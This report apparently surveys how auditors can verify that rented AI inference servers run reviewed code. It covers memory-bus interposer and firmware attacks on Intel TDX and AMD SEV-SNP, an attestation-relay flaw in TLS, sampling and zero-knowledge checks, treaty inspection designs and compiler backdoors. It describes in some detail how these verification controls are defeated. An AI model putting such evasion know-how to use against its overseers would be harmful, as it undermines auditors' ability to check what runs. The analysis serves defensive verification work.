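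With this access, the researchers switched a victim's machine into debug mode, copied its memory unencrypted and then restored the original setting, so the victim's attestation status never changed. They also started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate one, so Intel's firmware issued a valid report that misidentified the software running on it.

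The second result matters more to an auditor who suspects the model owner, because it would let an altered service pass as the reviewed one. It also works in TDX's stricter memory-protection mode, cryptographic integrity. The debug attack works only in the default mode (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026). However, an owner would need more help to use DDRop than TEE.fail, because DDRop's interposer has to be in the server that produces the false report, whereas an Intel key stolen with TEE.fail works anywhere.

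### Why Intel and AMD call physical attacks out of scope

AMD replied to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model, the statement of which attackers the product should withstand. Intel likewise says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Intel lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 among the platforms the research covers.

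The two companies do defend against some physical attacks. Encryption, for example, protects against a thief who removes a memory module and reads it elsewhere. They exclude attacks by someone who attaches equipment to a running server, because they designed these products for data centres, where the operator is supposed to keep such people out. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption on current chips. The Hacker News (2025) reports a similar view from the Battering RAM researchers, who said that a defence against their attack would require a fundamental redesign.

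This position is consistent, and AMD had published it years before these attacks. But as De Meulemeester and colleagues argue, it fits badly with the way the industry sells confidential computing, as protection even from the cloud provider, because the provider can open the server. Chuang and colleagues point out that some blockchain networks accept any machine with a valid report, wherever it is, so the person running the machine may be the person the protection is meant to stop.

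As a result, TEE.fail has no CVE number, the identifier that public catalogues use for security flaws. An auditor who checks a server's components against such a catalogue would find nothing about it.

### Fabricked, Mior and Skyfall: attacks from the host's software

AMD does claim to protect guests from a hostile hypervisor and hostile host firmware. Three attacks disclosed in 2026 defeated that protection without an interposer, and AMD has treated all three as flaws to fix.

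Two of them exploit the way an AMD server starts. The chip's security processor fills in a table called the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory and who may change it. This table stops the hypervisor from writing to a guest's memory. The security processor writes the table to memory through the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the chip's parts to each other and to memory. The host firmware sets some of the network's routing rules, even though AMD doesn't trust that firmware.

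Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, changed these rules so that the security processor's writes never reached memory. The start-up still finished normally, but the table lacked the protections it should have had. The hypervisor could then edit the table and overwrite the page where the chip keeps a guest's security settings and launch measurement.

In one test, the researchers switched on debugging after the guest had already obtained its report. The settings are encrypted, so the researchers could only overwrite them with unpredictable values, each with a 50% chance of setting the right bit. Over 1,006 trials, switching on debugging took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The auditor's check that debugging was off would have been correct at the time but out of date moments later. In another test, the researchers copied a harmless guest's measurement into an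 altered guest, which then passed attestation every time.

The attacker in Schlüter and colleagues' model needs control of the hypervisor and the host firmware, but not physical access. Many server boards reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, so an ordinary intruder might control only the hypervisor. But a large cloud provider often has its own boards made and can install any firmware it likes on them.

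Mior, also developed at ETH Zurich, uses a similar technique and works on firmware with the Fabricked fix. The researchers suspected that the security processor reads values back to check that they arrived. *Mior* (2026) explains that the attack therefore redirects both reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The researchers used a graphics card, which returned the expected values while part of the real table stayed empty. They could then read and change a guest's memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The attack needs a graphics card or similar device, which an AI server is likely to have.

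The Mior team tested one processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation, and found that ciphertext hiding made no difference. The team thinks the two previous generations may also be affected but could not test them.

Skyfall, an attack from researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, recovers data from the processor's cache rather than forging anything. The cache is a small, fast store for recently used data. If a hypervisor deliberately makes a guest fail to start, part of the guest's saved state stays in the cache, and the hypervisor can infer its contents by exploiting a shortcut in how the chip searches the cache. According to *SKYFALL*, the same weakness exposes decrypted microcode, the processor's internal code. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine, but they had changed its kernel to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could get the same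 effect by running the guest one step at a time.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the attacker gains | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked, April 2026 | Hypervisor and host firmware | Reads and changes guest memory; forges measurements | Firmware fix |
| Mior, November 2026 | Hypervisor, host firmware, and a device such as a graphics card | Reads and changes guest memory; forges measurements | Security firmware dated August 12; platform firmware due to reach server makers in December |
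| Skyfall, November 2026 | Hypervisor | Reads some guest data, including keys | Microcode dated August 12; platform firmware due to reach server makers in November |

None of this shows that Intel's TDX is safer against a hostile host. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine Intel's equivalent network too, but gave up because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. They cite a Google review that looked for such weaknesses in TDX and found none, although the reviewers complained about missing specifications and source code. AMD publishes more of its code, which probably helped the researchers find its flaws.

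### Refusing old firmware

An auditor can protect against the repaired flaws by setting a minimum firmware version. Fabricked and Mior falsify the measurement, but the firmware version in the report should still be correct, because AMD's signing key depends on that version. For Skyfall, the auditor has to check the microcode version.

Choosing when to raise the minimum is difficult because AMD's fixes go first to the server makers and then to the cloud provider, which has to install them and restart its machines. An auditor who raises the minimum at once may reject every server in a cloud, but one who waits accepts servers with a known vulnerability. Even an auditor who demanded the Fabricked fix in May 2026 would have accepted servers that were vulnerable to Mior.

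Customers also tend to learn about flaws last. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, eight months before it was made public. They say disclosure is awkward in this field because cloud providers, who are also the potential attackers, have to learn of a flaw before their customers do in order to fix it.

Requiring a minimum version does not protect against TEE.fail, because an attacker who has extracted a key from a fully updated Intel server can use it to sign reports that show a fully updated server.

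### A genuine report from another machine

The remaining attack does not alter the report. An auditor or user normally reaches the server over TLS, the protocol that protects connections to websites. In attested TLS, the server also sends its attestation report during the handshake, when the two sides set up the connection. The client continues only if it accepts the report.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, showed that an attacker can divert such a connection to a different machine. They used ProVerif, software that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks, to analyse seven ways of tying the report to the connection. None of the seven prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

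In the simplest of the seven methods, the report contains only a random number that the client sent at the start of the handshake. The attacker's machine answers the client, forwards the number to a genuine server, and passes that server's report back. The number matches, so the client accepts the report and sends its data, encrypted, to the attacker. Sardar and colleagues list Meta's AI system as using this method. SC Media identifies the system as Private Processing for WhatsApp.

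Adding the server's public key to the report makes the attack harder, because the attacker then needs the matching private key. Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI and a demonstration by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, all do this, but the researchers consider all three vulnerable. An attacker might steal the key with an interposer or through a side channel. In some designs, someone outside the protected environment creates the key and supplies it to the server, so that person doesn't need to steal it. If that person is the model owner, the extra check gives the auditor very little assurance.

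*CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware. The developers completely redesigned the affected part of the software in version 0.7.0, but the flaw remained. No patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026, so NVD advised customers to keep firmware up to date and check every field in the attestation report until one was available. These steps make the private key harder to steal but don't correct the protocol.

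The flaw got a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked. A score of 7.5 seems high for Cocos AI, since the attacker has to obtain the key first, but it is easier to justify for the method that relies on the random number alone.

Sardar and colleagues trace the problem to tying the report to a server that hasn't yet proved its identity. They recommend attesting after the handshake, when the report can include a value that both sides derive from the established connection. A report relayed from another server would then contain the wrong value. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, has a working group on the subject.

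From the auditor's point of view, the model owner is the person most likely to attempt a diversion. The owner could keep one server running the reviewed software and present its reports as if they came from a hundred others that run a cheaper model. Even a sound protocol would protect only the connections on which someone checks the report. If the auditor checks and the users' software doesn't, the owner can send the auditor to the server with the reviewed software and everyone else to the others.

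### The guards and technicians return to the TCB

Trask and colleagues argued that a provider and a chip maker would have to collude, but this assumes the hardware has no flaw that lets the provider in alone. Fabricked and Mior exploited such flaws and worked until providers installed the fixes. TEE.fail and DDRop still work for anyone who can open the server, and chips already in use will not get an update to their memory encryption.

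The people who can open the server are therefore back in the trusted computing base. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, system administrators and contractors with access to the racks, anyone who handles the machine or its memory modules before installation, and police or other authorities who can compel access. Security guards must be trusted too, since the attacks need only a few minutes alone with the machine. Confidential computing still makes attacks by a provider's remote administrators harder, provided that the firmware is current, but customers must trust whoever runs the building.

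A standard Intel or AMD attestation report contains no evidence of where the processor is, so the auditor may not know which building it is in. A server in a guarded data centre and one in the model owner's garage can produce equally valid reports.

### Proof of Cloud

One response is to add evidence of location. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose a design called Data Center Execution Assurance, which combines the processor's report with a quote from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. In its stronger form, for servers that a customer rents whole, the design works roughly as follows:

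1. The provider issues a certificate for the endorsement key of the TPM in each of its servers. The certificate vouches that the TPM belongs to a server in the provider's data centres.
2. When the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the firmware, the boot loader and the hypervisor into the TPM's PCRs.
3. The confidential virtual machine gets a virtual TPM, whose attestation key is usable only while those PCRs hold the expected values. This ties the virtual TPM to the physical one.
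4. As the virtual machine boots, Intel's registers and the virtual TPM's PCRs both record its firmware, settings and kernel.
5. Software inside the virtual machine obtains a report from the processor and a quote from the virtual TPM, and links the two cryptographically.
6. The auditor checks that the report leads back to Intel and the quote leads back to the provider. The auditor also confirms that both describe the same boot.

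The last comparison is complicated because the two sets of registers are organised differently. PCR0 corresponds to Intel's launch measurement, for instance, while PCRs 2 to 5 together correspond to one of Intel's additional registers. Software in the virtual machine may have to recompute some values from the event log before they match. Comparing PCR0 alone would not be enough, because many machines start with the same firmware and so have the same PCR0 value.

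Matching values alone don't prove that the evidence came from one server, since anyone can boot the same image on two machines. An attacker could try to combine a processor report from a server at home with a TPM quote from a rented one. The link in step 5 is meant to prevent this. Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that the design resists such combinations even if the host's software is malicious, and they built a working version on Google Cloud servers with TDX.

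In the more common arrangement, the customer rents a confidential virtual machine and the provider runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM. The auditor cannot check the hypervisor's measurements and has to trust the provider for the TPM's half of the evidence. If that half fails, the auditor has only the processor's report. It is worse if the processor's half fails. An attacker who has stolen an Intel key can forge that half, which would leave the provider's certificate as the only evidence worth much.

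### What Proof of Cloud assumes about the provider

Proof of Cloud shows whose data centre a server is in, but it doesn't stop anyone from attaching an interposer. The auditor still has to decide whether that company would allow or carry out an attack. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". They argue that a provider caught tampering with its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain.

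This is a reasonable assumption about a large provider with thousands of customers and no stake in the AI service. It fits the running example fairly well, because the model owner normally can't walk into the provider's data centre. It is much less reasonable for a bribed technician, who doesn't bear the company's losses, or for a government order that the provider has to obey in secret. It fails when the provider also owns the model.

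The design also depends on the TPM and on an accurate certificate for it. An attacker who could use the TPM slot flaw of August 2026 to pass off an outside attestation key might falsely claim to be in a data centre, unless the verifier takes the precautions the Trusted Computing Group recommends.

For now, few auditors could use it. The comparison in step 6 isn't possible on AMD's SEV-SNP, which has no equivalent of Intel's additional registers, or on Azure's design, where the paravisor's virtual TPM and the processor's report cover different components. Among the three largest providers, that leaves only TDX on Google Cloud. AMD's provider-specific signing keys, which Amazon uses, already give a weaker indication of location.

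A simpler alternative is a list of approved processors. Each Intel report contains an identifier unique to the chip, so a trusted party could inspect the servers in a data centre, record their identifiers, and have verifiers reject every other chip. A key stolen from a chip that isn't on the list would then be useless. But somebody has to inspect the servers, keep the list up to date, and notice if a machine leaves the building. Chuang and colleagues consider such a list stricter than checking the location, and say that several blockchain projects are adopting one approach or the other.

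## Whether a hardware root of trust can be avoided

Researchers have extracted or bypassed the secrets in Intel's and AMD's chips, so an auditor might look for a way to check a rented server without relying on such secrets. Some researchers think there isn't one. Shankar, Chew and Tygar (2004), in *Side effects are not sufficient to authenticate software*, attacked a system that tried to do without trusted hardware, and concluded that "trusted hardware is necessary for practical, secure remote client authentication". The argument for this view goes roughly like this:

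1. A remote auditor knows only what the server sends.
2. Whoever controls the server can make it send any message that an honest server's software could compute.
3. A message is therefore evidence of honesty only if producing it takes something that this person can't imitate.
4. A secret key that hardware uses but never reveals is one such thing.
5. Nothing else is.
6. So a remote auditor needs a secret held in the server's hardware.

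The argument depends on step 5, which is a claim about every possible alternative.

Even if step 5 is true, the argument supports only the need for some secret that the server's controller can't read. That doesn't require a TPM, since AMD's security processor, Intel's processors and Amazon's Nitro system all hold such secrets. The argument also doesn't apply to the auditor's own computer. Every method of checking relies on that computer, but the auditor can choose it and keep it in a locked room.

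### Timing the server

The oldest alternative uses a deadline instead of a secret. The auditor sends a random challenge, and the server must quickly compute a checksum that depends on its own memory. A server with altered software has to do extra work to get the right checksum, so its answer should arrive late.

Shankar and colleagues attacked Genuinity, a system of this kind that Rick Kennell and Leah Jamieson published in 2003. Genuinity mixed details of the processor's internal state into the checksum, because these are slow to simulate. A genuine 133 MHz computer took 7.93 seconds to compute the checksum. The deadline was 10.72 seconds, the time an idealised simulator needed on a much faster machine.

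The attack placed a slightly altered checksum program in an unused part of the memory page that held the original, rather than simulating the processor. When the challenge required a byte from the altered part, the program supplied the original value. This took so little extra time that the answer still met the deadline. Genuinity's designers declined to share their code, so Shankar and colleagues tested the attack on their own reconstruction of it.

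They also raised the broader objection that a dishonest machine can forward the challenge to an honest one and pass back the answer. They imagined a company selling this service to video game cheaters for $2 a month. *ASSURED* (2018) concludes that timing checks work only over a direct connection, so they are unsuitable for the internet. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, adds that these checks assume the device gets no outside help and nobody can make the checksum run faster. Neither assumption is safe when the machine's owner can rent a faster server nearby.

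Doku and Dinda (2025), in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, describe a much stronger version. Their device treats its memory as a list of numbers v₀, v₁, … and computes

H = Σ (vᵢ ⊕ sᵢ) × xⁱ mod p

where p is a prime number, the verifier picks x at random, the values sᵢ come from other random numbers the verifier sends, and ⊕ is a simple way of combining two binary numbers. In a mathematical model of a computer, any program that gets the right answer needs a minimum amount of time and memory. The device's fast memory is already full, so malware has to move something into slower memory and back on every pass. If it moves S bytes at B bytes per second, P passes add at least P × S/B seconds.

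A test on a small ARM computer made 500 passes over 192 KB of memory in about ten seconds and could detect a single added instruction. The test needs no secret, so it is a counterexample to step 5. But a remote auditor can't ensure any of the conditions it requires. The verifier must physically possess the device and attach a trusted timer to it, the device's clock speed must stay fixed, and nobody may have modified the hardware.

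Memory size is another difficulty. At the prototype's speed, one pass over a terabyte would take more than a day, although a server processor would be faster. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022) rejects software-based attestation for data centres, partly because existing methods suit simple devices and attackers have defeated some of them by compressing memory to make room for malware.

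A related test fills all of a server's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at short notice. Reading local memory takes up to about 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two, according to Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. A probe next to the server might detect this difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration. Filling the working memory of a large group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. Passing the test shows that the server had no room for anything else at that moment, but not what it loads afterwards.

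*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger et al., 2023) presents a timing method that needs no special hardware support in the GPU, and describes it as already practical. However, the timer runs inside an Intel SGX enclave on the same server, so the auditor again relies on Intel's secret.

### Re-running a sample of the work

The auditor in the running example already has the code and weights, so there is a more direct approach:

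1. For each request, the model owner publishes a hash of the prompt, the answer and the settings. This commits the owner to them without publishing them.
2. Later, the auditor picks some requests at random.
3. The owner hands over the prompts and answers, and the auditor checks them against the hashes.
4. The auditor runs the reviewed model on the same prompts and compares the answers.

The owner has to publish the hashes before knowing which requests the auditor will pick. If the owner cheats on a fraction p of requests and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of missing every instance is (1 − p)ⁿ. Cankaya gives these results:

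| Requests checked | Share of cheating that a clean result rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | Above 2.95% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.30% |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% |

The total number of requests doesn't affect these figures, so checking a huge service takes no more samples than checking a small one. An owner who uses a cheaper model to save money has to use it often, and sampling will catch that. Sampling is poor at catching rare, targeted tampering. If the owner alters one answer in a million, 10,000 checks have about a 1% chance of finding it.

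Comparing answers is hard because the same model can give slightly different results on different chips, with different software or with different numbers of simultaneous requests. These differences arise because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. According to Cankaya, an auditor can reproduce the original result exactly if the owner records the chip type, the weights, the software versions, how the work was divided between chips and how many requests ran together. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, using an emulator not yet optimised for speed.

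This does not require a secret in the server's hardware, but the published hashes must match the answers users received. Otherwise the owner could publish hashes of genuine answers and send users different ones. Users' software could check the answers it receives against the hashes, or someone could record the traffic independently.

### Auditing a model without seeing its weights

Many customers aren't allowed to see the weights, so they can't re-run the model themselves. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system designed for these customers that covers both inference and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

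AFTUNE divides the model's layers into blocks. As the model runs, the provider saves the numbers that pass from each block to the next and sends hashes of them to the customer. The customer later picks some blocks to check. A TEE on the provider's side loads each chosen block, recomputes its output from the saved input, and compares the result with the saved output. Each block's output is also the next block's input, so the checks form a chain. A TEE too small to hold the whole model can still check one block at a time, and the main computation can run at nearly full speed on ordinary GPUs.

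The ranges below cover several block sizes:

| | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time for inference | 7–15% | 4–14% |
| Saved data per inference request | 0.9–3.2 MB | 0.8–3.8 MB |
| Time to check an inference request | 17.5–27 seconds | 6.3–12.5 seconds |
| Extra time for fine-tuning | 11–28% | 18–36% |
| Saved data per 2,048 training samples | 179–304 GB | 131–201 GB |
| Time to check one fine-tuning block | 30–122 seconds | 21–76 seconds |

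For Llama-3.1-8B, Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of blocks would have a 99.3% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the training steps. Smaller changes are harder to catch. If the provider replaces the whole model for just one training step, checking 20% of blocks has an 87–98% chance of catching it, depending on the block size. If the provider alters a tenth of the parameters at one step, checking half the blocks has only a 50–75% chance of catching it.

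Rounding is a problem here too, because AFTUNE has to accept small differences between the GPU's results and the TEE's. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, these differences can be as large as the changes an attacker would need to alter an answer. Jin and colleagues therefore say that inference needs at least 32-bit numbers, although they doubt that an attacker could compute the right changes fast enough for a live service. They used bfloat16 by default, so the inference figures in the table probably don't include the overhead of switching to 32 bits, which doubles the size of the weights.

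AFTUNE relies on a hardware root of trust, which Jin and colleagues identify as the trusted execution environment (TEE). They tested the system with Intel's TEE, so a forged Intel report could defeat the audit. AFTUNE needs the TEE because the weights are kept secret from the customer. An auditor with a copy of the weights could recompute the same blocks on another computer without a TEE.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

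A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a particular result without revealing its private inputs. The model's owner publishes a hash of the weights once. The server can then prove that a model with those weights produced a certain answer from a certain prompt, and the auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

This is the clearest counterexample to step 5. Someone who controls the server completely still can't make a convincing proof of a false result, because that would require breaking the underlying mathematics. The auditor has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but nothing about the server.

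The difficulty is that proving an inference can take thousands of times as much work as running it, according to Jin and colleagues. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (the pieces of text a model works with).

That is far too slow for every request, but it may be practical for a sample. Cankaya calculates that a company with 200,000 GPUs could set aside 100 of them and produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs were valid, they would rule out a cheating rate above 0.028% of requests. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 GPUs for the same result, if proving time keeps growing as it did in zkLLM's tests on much smaller models.

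These proofs also describe a slightly different computation from the one that produced the user's answer, because they use whole numbers while GPUs use rounded floating-point numbers. Nobody has yet found a practical way to reproduce a GPU's exact rounding inside a proof.

A zero-knowledge proof can hide the weights from the auditor, but the server still has to read the prompt.

### Computing on encrypted data

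Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. The user encrypts a prompt, the server runs the model on the encrypted version, and the user decrypts the answer. The server never has the key, so an intruder or dishonest owner who copied everything in its memory couldn't read the prompt. The user has to trust the encryption and their own device.

This protects the prompt but doesn't by itself show which model the server used, so an auditor would need another check. It also takes a lot of computation, though the source cited here doesn't measure how much. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) reports that researchers appear to agree that TEEs are more practical for private inference.

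### Inspectors, guards and network taps

Another option is to send an inspector, who can confirm which machine is answering, install the reviewed software and lock the case. This provides the physical access that timing checks need. But an inspector can't see everything inside a chip. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any parts. Inspection is also useful only while somebody keeps watching the machine.

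Cankaya combines inspection with re-running in a design for a treaty between rival countries. The design is meant to work without any chip that both sides have to trust:

1. Devices on the network cables, called taps, hash all the traffic going in and out of a group of AI servers. Both sides receive the hashes, but the traffic stays in the building.
2. The servers' owner stores the traffic, or a means of reproducing it exactly.
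3. The verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner feeds the matching traffic into an isolated auditing system in the same building.
4. At least three sets of computers re-run the work and check it against the treaty's rules. One set is trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
5. If all three agree, the auditing system releases a short verdict.

The two sides must share some components, such as the splitters that copy each signal to both. These splitters are simple pieces of joined glass fibre, which either side can examine under a microscope.

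Neither side has to trust the other's chips, so the claim is fair. But the verifier still depends on its own hardware (taps and computers inside the owner's building) and on guards to stop anyone replacing that equipment or running a cable around the taps. In effect, the design replaces a secret inside the server with equipment and people that the verifier trusts.

Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya's target is for it to cost less than 10% of the price of the AI hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that states could get around both chip-based checks and network taps until much more research is done. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews closer to ready, but it is unclear how well these would work against people determined to hide something.

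An ordinary audit doesn't need most of these precautions. Independent taps could still help, because they would record what the server sent to users.

### MIRI's researchers disagree about TEEs

Gloria Z, who wrote as a fellow in MIRI's technical governance programme but not on MIRI's behalf, argues mostly in favour of TEEs. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil already use them for private AI services, so companies have a commercial reason to fix the problems with TEEs. An auditor can request the same evidence that a user's app requests, without seeing anyone's prompts. The measured software can also include safety filters and logging, so a service could be private and still follow rules that outsiders can check.

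Gloria Z also raises serious objections. Outsiders can't inspect how chips are designed and made, and have to trust the makers to protect the signing keys. A TEE's report also covers only one virtual machine, and the hypervisor could start another with no monitoring. A data centre that secretly used 1% of its 10,000 GPUs could perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, in roughly 100 days.

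Gloria Z proposes making chips easier to inspect by building on open designs such as OpenTitan. Cankaya advises against putting much effort into chips that rival countries could both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have worked on this problem for three decades and, by Cankaya's account, have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

Much of this disagreement depends on who might cheat. A government may pressure a chip maker or study its products for years. A company that wants to save money on inference usually can't, so TEEs are more useful to the auditor than to a treaty inspector. Cheap attacks such as TEE.fail still make TEEs unsafe to rely on alone.

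### Correct answers and secret prompts

Whether a hardware secret is unavoidable depends on what the auditor wants to show:

| Method | Can it show that an answer is correct? | Can it keep prompts secret from the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Report signed by the server's hardware | Indirectly, by identifying the software | Yes, if the software doesn't leak them and the hardware is secure |
| Timing or memory challenge | No | No |
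| Re-running a sample | Yes, except for rare cheating | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No |
| Computing on encrypted data | Not by itself | Yes |
| Physical inspection | Indirectly, by confirming the software | Only while trusted people guard the machine |

Re-running can't show that prompts stayed secret, because copying a prompt doesn't change the answer. It would probably have missed the intruder at NEAR AI, for example. Re-running can also make privacy worse, since the owner has to keep prompts for the auditor to check later. A service that promises zero data retention can't keep them.

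Checking that answers are correct doesn't require a hardware secret. An auditor with the weights can re-run a few thousand requests at a reasonable cost, and zero-knowledge proofs may become practical for auditors without the weights. Encrypted computation can, in principle, also keep prompts secret from whoever runs the server without a hardware secret. But it is too expensive today for large models, so an auditor who can't post guards at the server needs a secret in its hardware, though not necessarily in a TPM.

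The auditor in the running example wants to know that the server runs exactly the reviewed code, including the parts that don't affect its answers, and that requires evidence from the hardware too. Re-running some requests is still worthwhile because it can catch an owner who uses a stolen Intel key to disguise a cheaper model.

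## Why auditors must rebuild the software from source, layer by layer

Attestation gives the auditor the hash of a binary, a file of machine instructions that a processor can run. But the auditor has read source code, the text that programmers write and a compiler translates into a binary. The hash alone doesn't show which source the binary came from. Suppose the owner says that the reviewed version has a hash beginning 7d2e, and the server reports the same hash. The auditor then knows only that the server runs whatever the owner compiled. If the auditor compiles the reviewed source and gets a binary with the same hash, the auditor no longer has to take the owner's word that the server's binary came from that source.

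*They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) describes three links between a running service and trustworthy code. Attestation links the service to a binary, rebuilding links the binary to source code, and reading the source shows whether it is safe. Without rebuilding, an auditor may review a program that the server isn't running. Rebuilding can confirm that the server runs the published source, but auditors still need to check that source for backdoors. The SGLang flaw behind the NEAR AI attack was in public source code, so a perfect rebuild would have reproduced it.

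Trask and colleagues say that rebuilding turns a measurement "from an opaque number into a meaningful one". A user can rely on someone else's rebuild, because one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted program.

Much of an AI service's code is in Python, which a server can run without compiling it beforehand, so the code the auditor reads is closer to what the server runs. But the Python interpreter is itself a compiled binary, as are the libraries that do the heavy arithmetic.

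### Why the same source can give different files

Two people who compile the same source often get files that behave identically but have different hashes. Wilde and colleagues list the usual causes. Some programs record the build time or build folder. File systems list files in different orders, archives store timestamps and owners, and some compilers generate random identifiers. In languages such as C, a program can also copy leftover values from memory into its output.

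A reproducible build removes these differences. AWS recommends fixing the exact version of every dependency and of the base container image, controlling the build environment, and eliminating variation in timestamps and file order. Outsiders still can't reproduce an image that contains a secret, such as a private key, because they would need to know everything in it. Another reason to keep the model owner's secrets out of the image, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, is that people could extract them.

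### How a build can add code that isn't in the source

The machine that compiles a program is an attractive target because one intrusion there reaches every customer. AWS Community's *Creating Attestable Builds with AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) describes the SolarWinds breach, which became public in December 2020. Attackers inside the company's build system added malicious code to updates that went to thousands of customers, including government agencies. The updates had valid signatures because the company itself had signed the altered files. The source code was clean, so reading it would not have revealed the change, but a reproducible build on an independent machine could have.

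The build tools may also have been altered before they arrive. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk about Intel SGX, in which the speaker showed that the build process downloaded some of its tools over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced them.

A build can be suspect even if no intruder has tampered with it. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the assurance fails if one interested party controls the build, because the others can't tell what that party added. In the running example, the model owner normally builds the image and has a motive to cheat.

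Compiling everything independently deals with these problems only if the auditor's own compiler is honest. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture by one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how a compiler could betray its users without leaving any trace in its source:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it recognises the Unix login program and compiles in a secret password.
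2. The attacker adds another change that recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both changes into it.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source once and installs the resulting binary as the official compiler.
4. The attacker restores the original source.

From then on, the source of both programs is clean. But anyone who compiles the compiler's source with the installed compiler gets another bad compiler, which adds the secret password to the login program. Thompson had read about the idea in an Air Force review of Multics, an earlier system.

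Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, says that Thompson successfully used the backdoored compiler against another group at Bell Labs and that nobody ever detected it. In a set of personal notes, *Trusting Trust*, thaliaarchi instead says that a colleague noticed the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. If that is right, a small bug exposed the attack, and a more careful attacker could have avoided the bug.

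### A bad tool that infects a whole operating system

Thompson's compiler has to recognise its own source, so a large enough rewrite of the compiler could stop the attack. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, avoided this weakness by using strip, a tool that removes unneeded information from finished programs and does not read source code. The Linux distribution NixOS runs strip on almost every program it builds.

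Like other distributions, NixOS needs some ready-made programs before it can compile anything. It starts from a *bootstrap seed* of about 20, including a compiler and `strip`, and uses them to rebuild its tools from source in several stages. The researchers altered only the seed's copy of `strip`. When the build compiled a new `strip` from clean source, the altered one processed the new file and inserted the malicious code into it. The new `strip` did the same to the next one, and the last could infect every other program it processed.

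The researchers built a complete graphical installer this way. Every package compiled, and almost every program on the installer contained the backdoor. The malicious code stayed silent during builds so that it wouldn't make a test fail. In the demonstration it only printed a message, but it could have stolen passwords.

Reproducible builds alone probably wouldn't reveal this attack, because if the owner and the auditor both start from the same infected seed, they should get the same infected files with matching hashes. The attack was a demonstration, and nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with the real seed. But it matters here because Amazon's reproducible process for building server images uses Nix, the same build system.

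### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler describes a test for a compiler with hidden code, called diverse double-compiling. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in 1998. The test needs the suspect compiler's binary, A, its published source, S, and an unrelated compiler, T. If c(S, X) means the result of compiling S with X, the auditor does the following:

1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the compiler's build isn't reproducible, and the auditor has to fix that before going on.
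2. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B = c(S, T).
3. Compile S again, this time with B, to get c(S, B).
4. Compare c(S, B) with A, bit for bit.

B will differ from A because T translates source code differently. But if A really came from S, A and B should behave the same way and produce the same file from the same source, so c(S, B) should be identical to A. If A contained a hidden backdoor, the two files would differ, because the auditor produced c(S, B) without running A.

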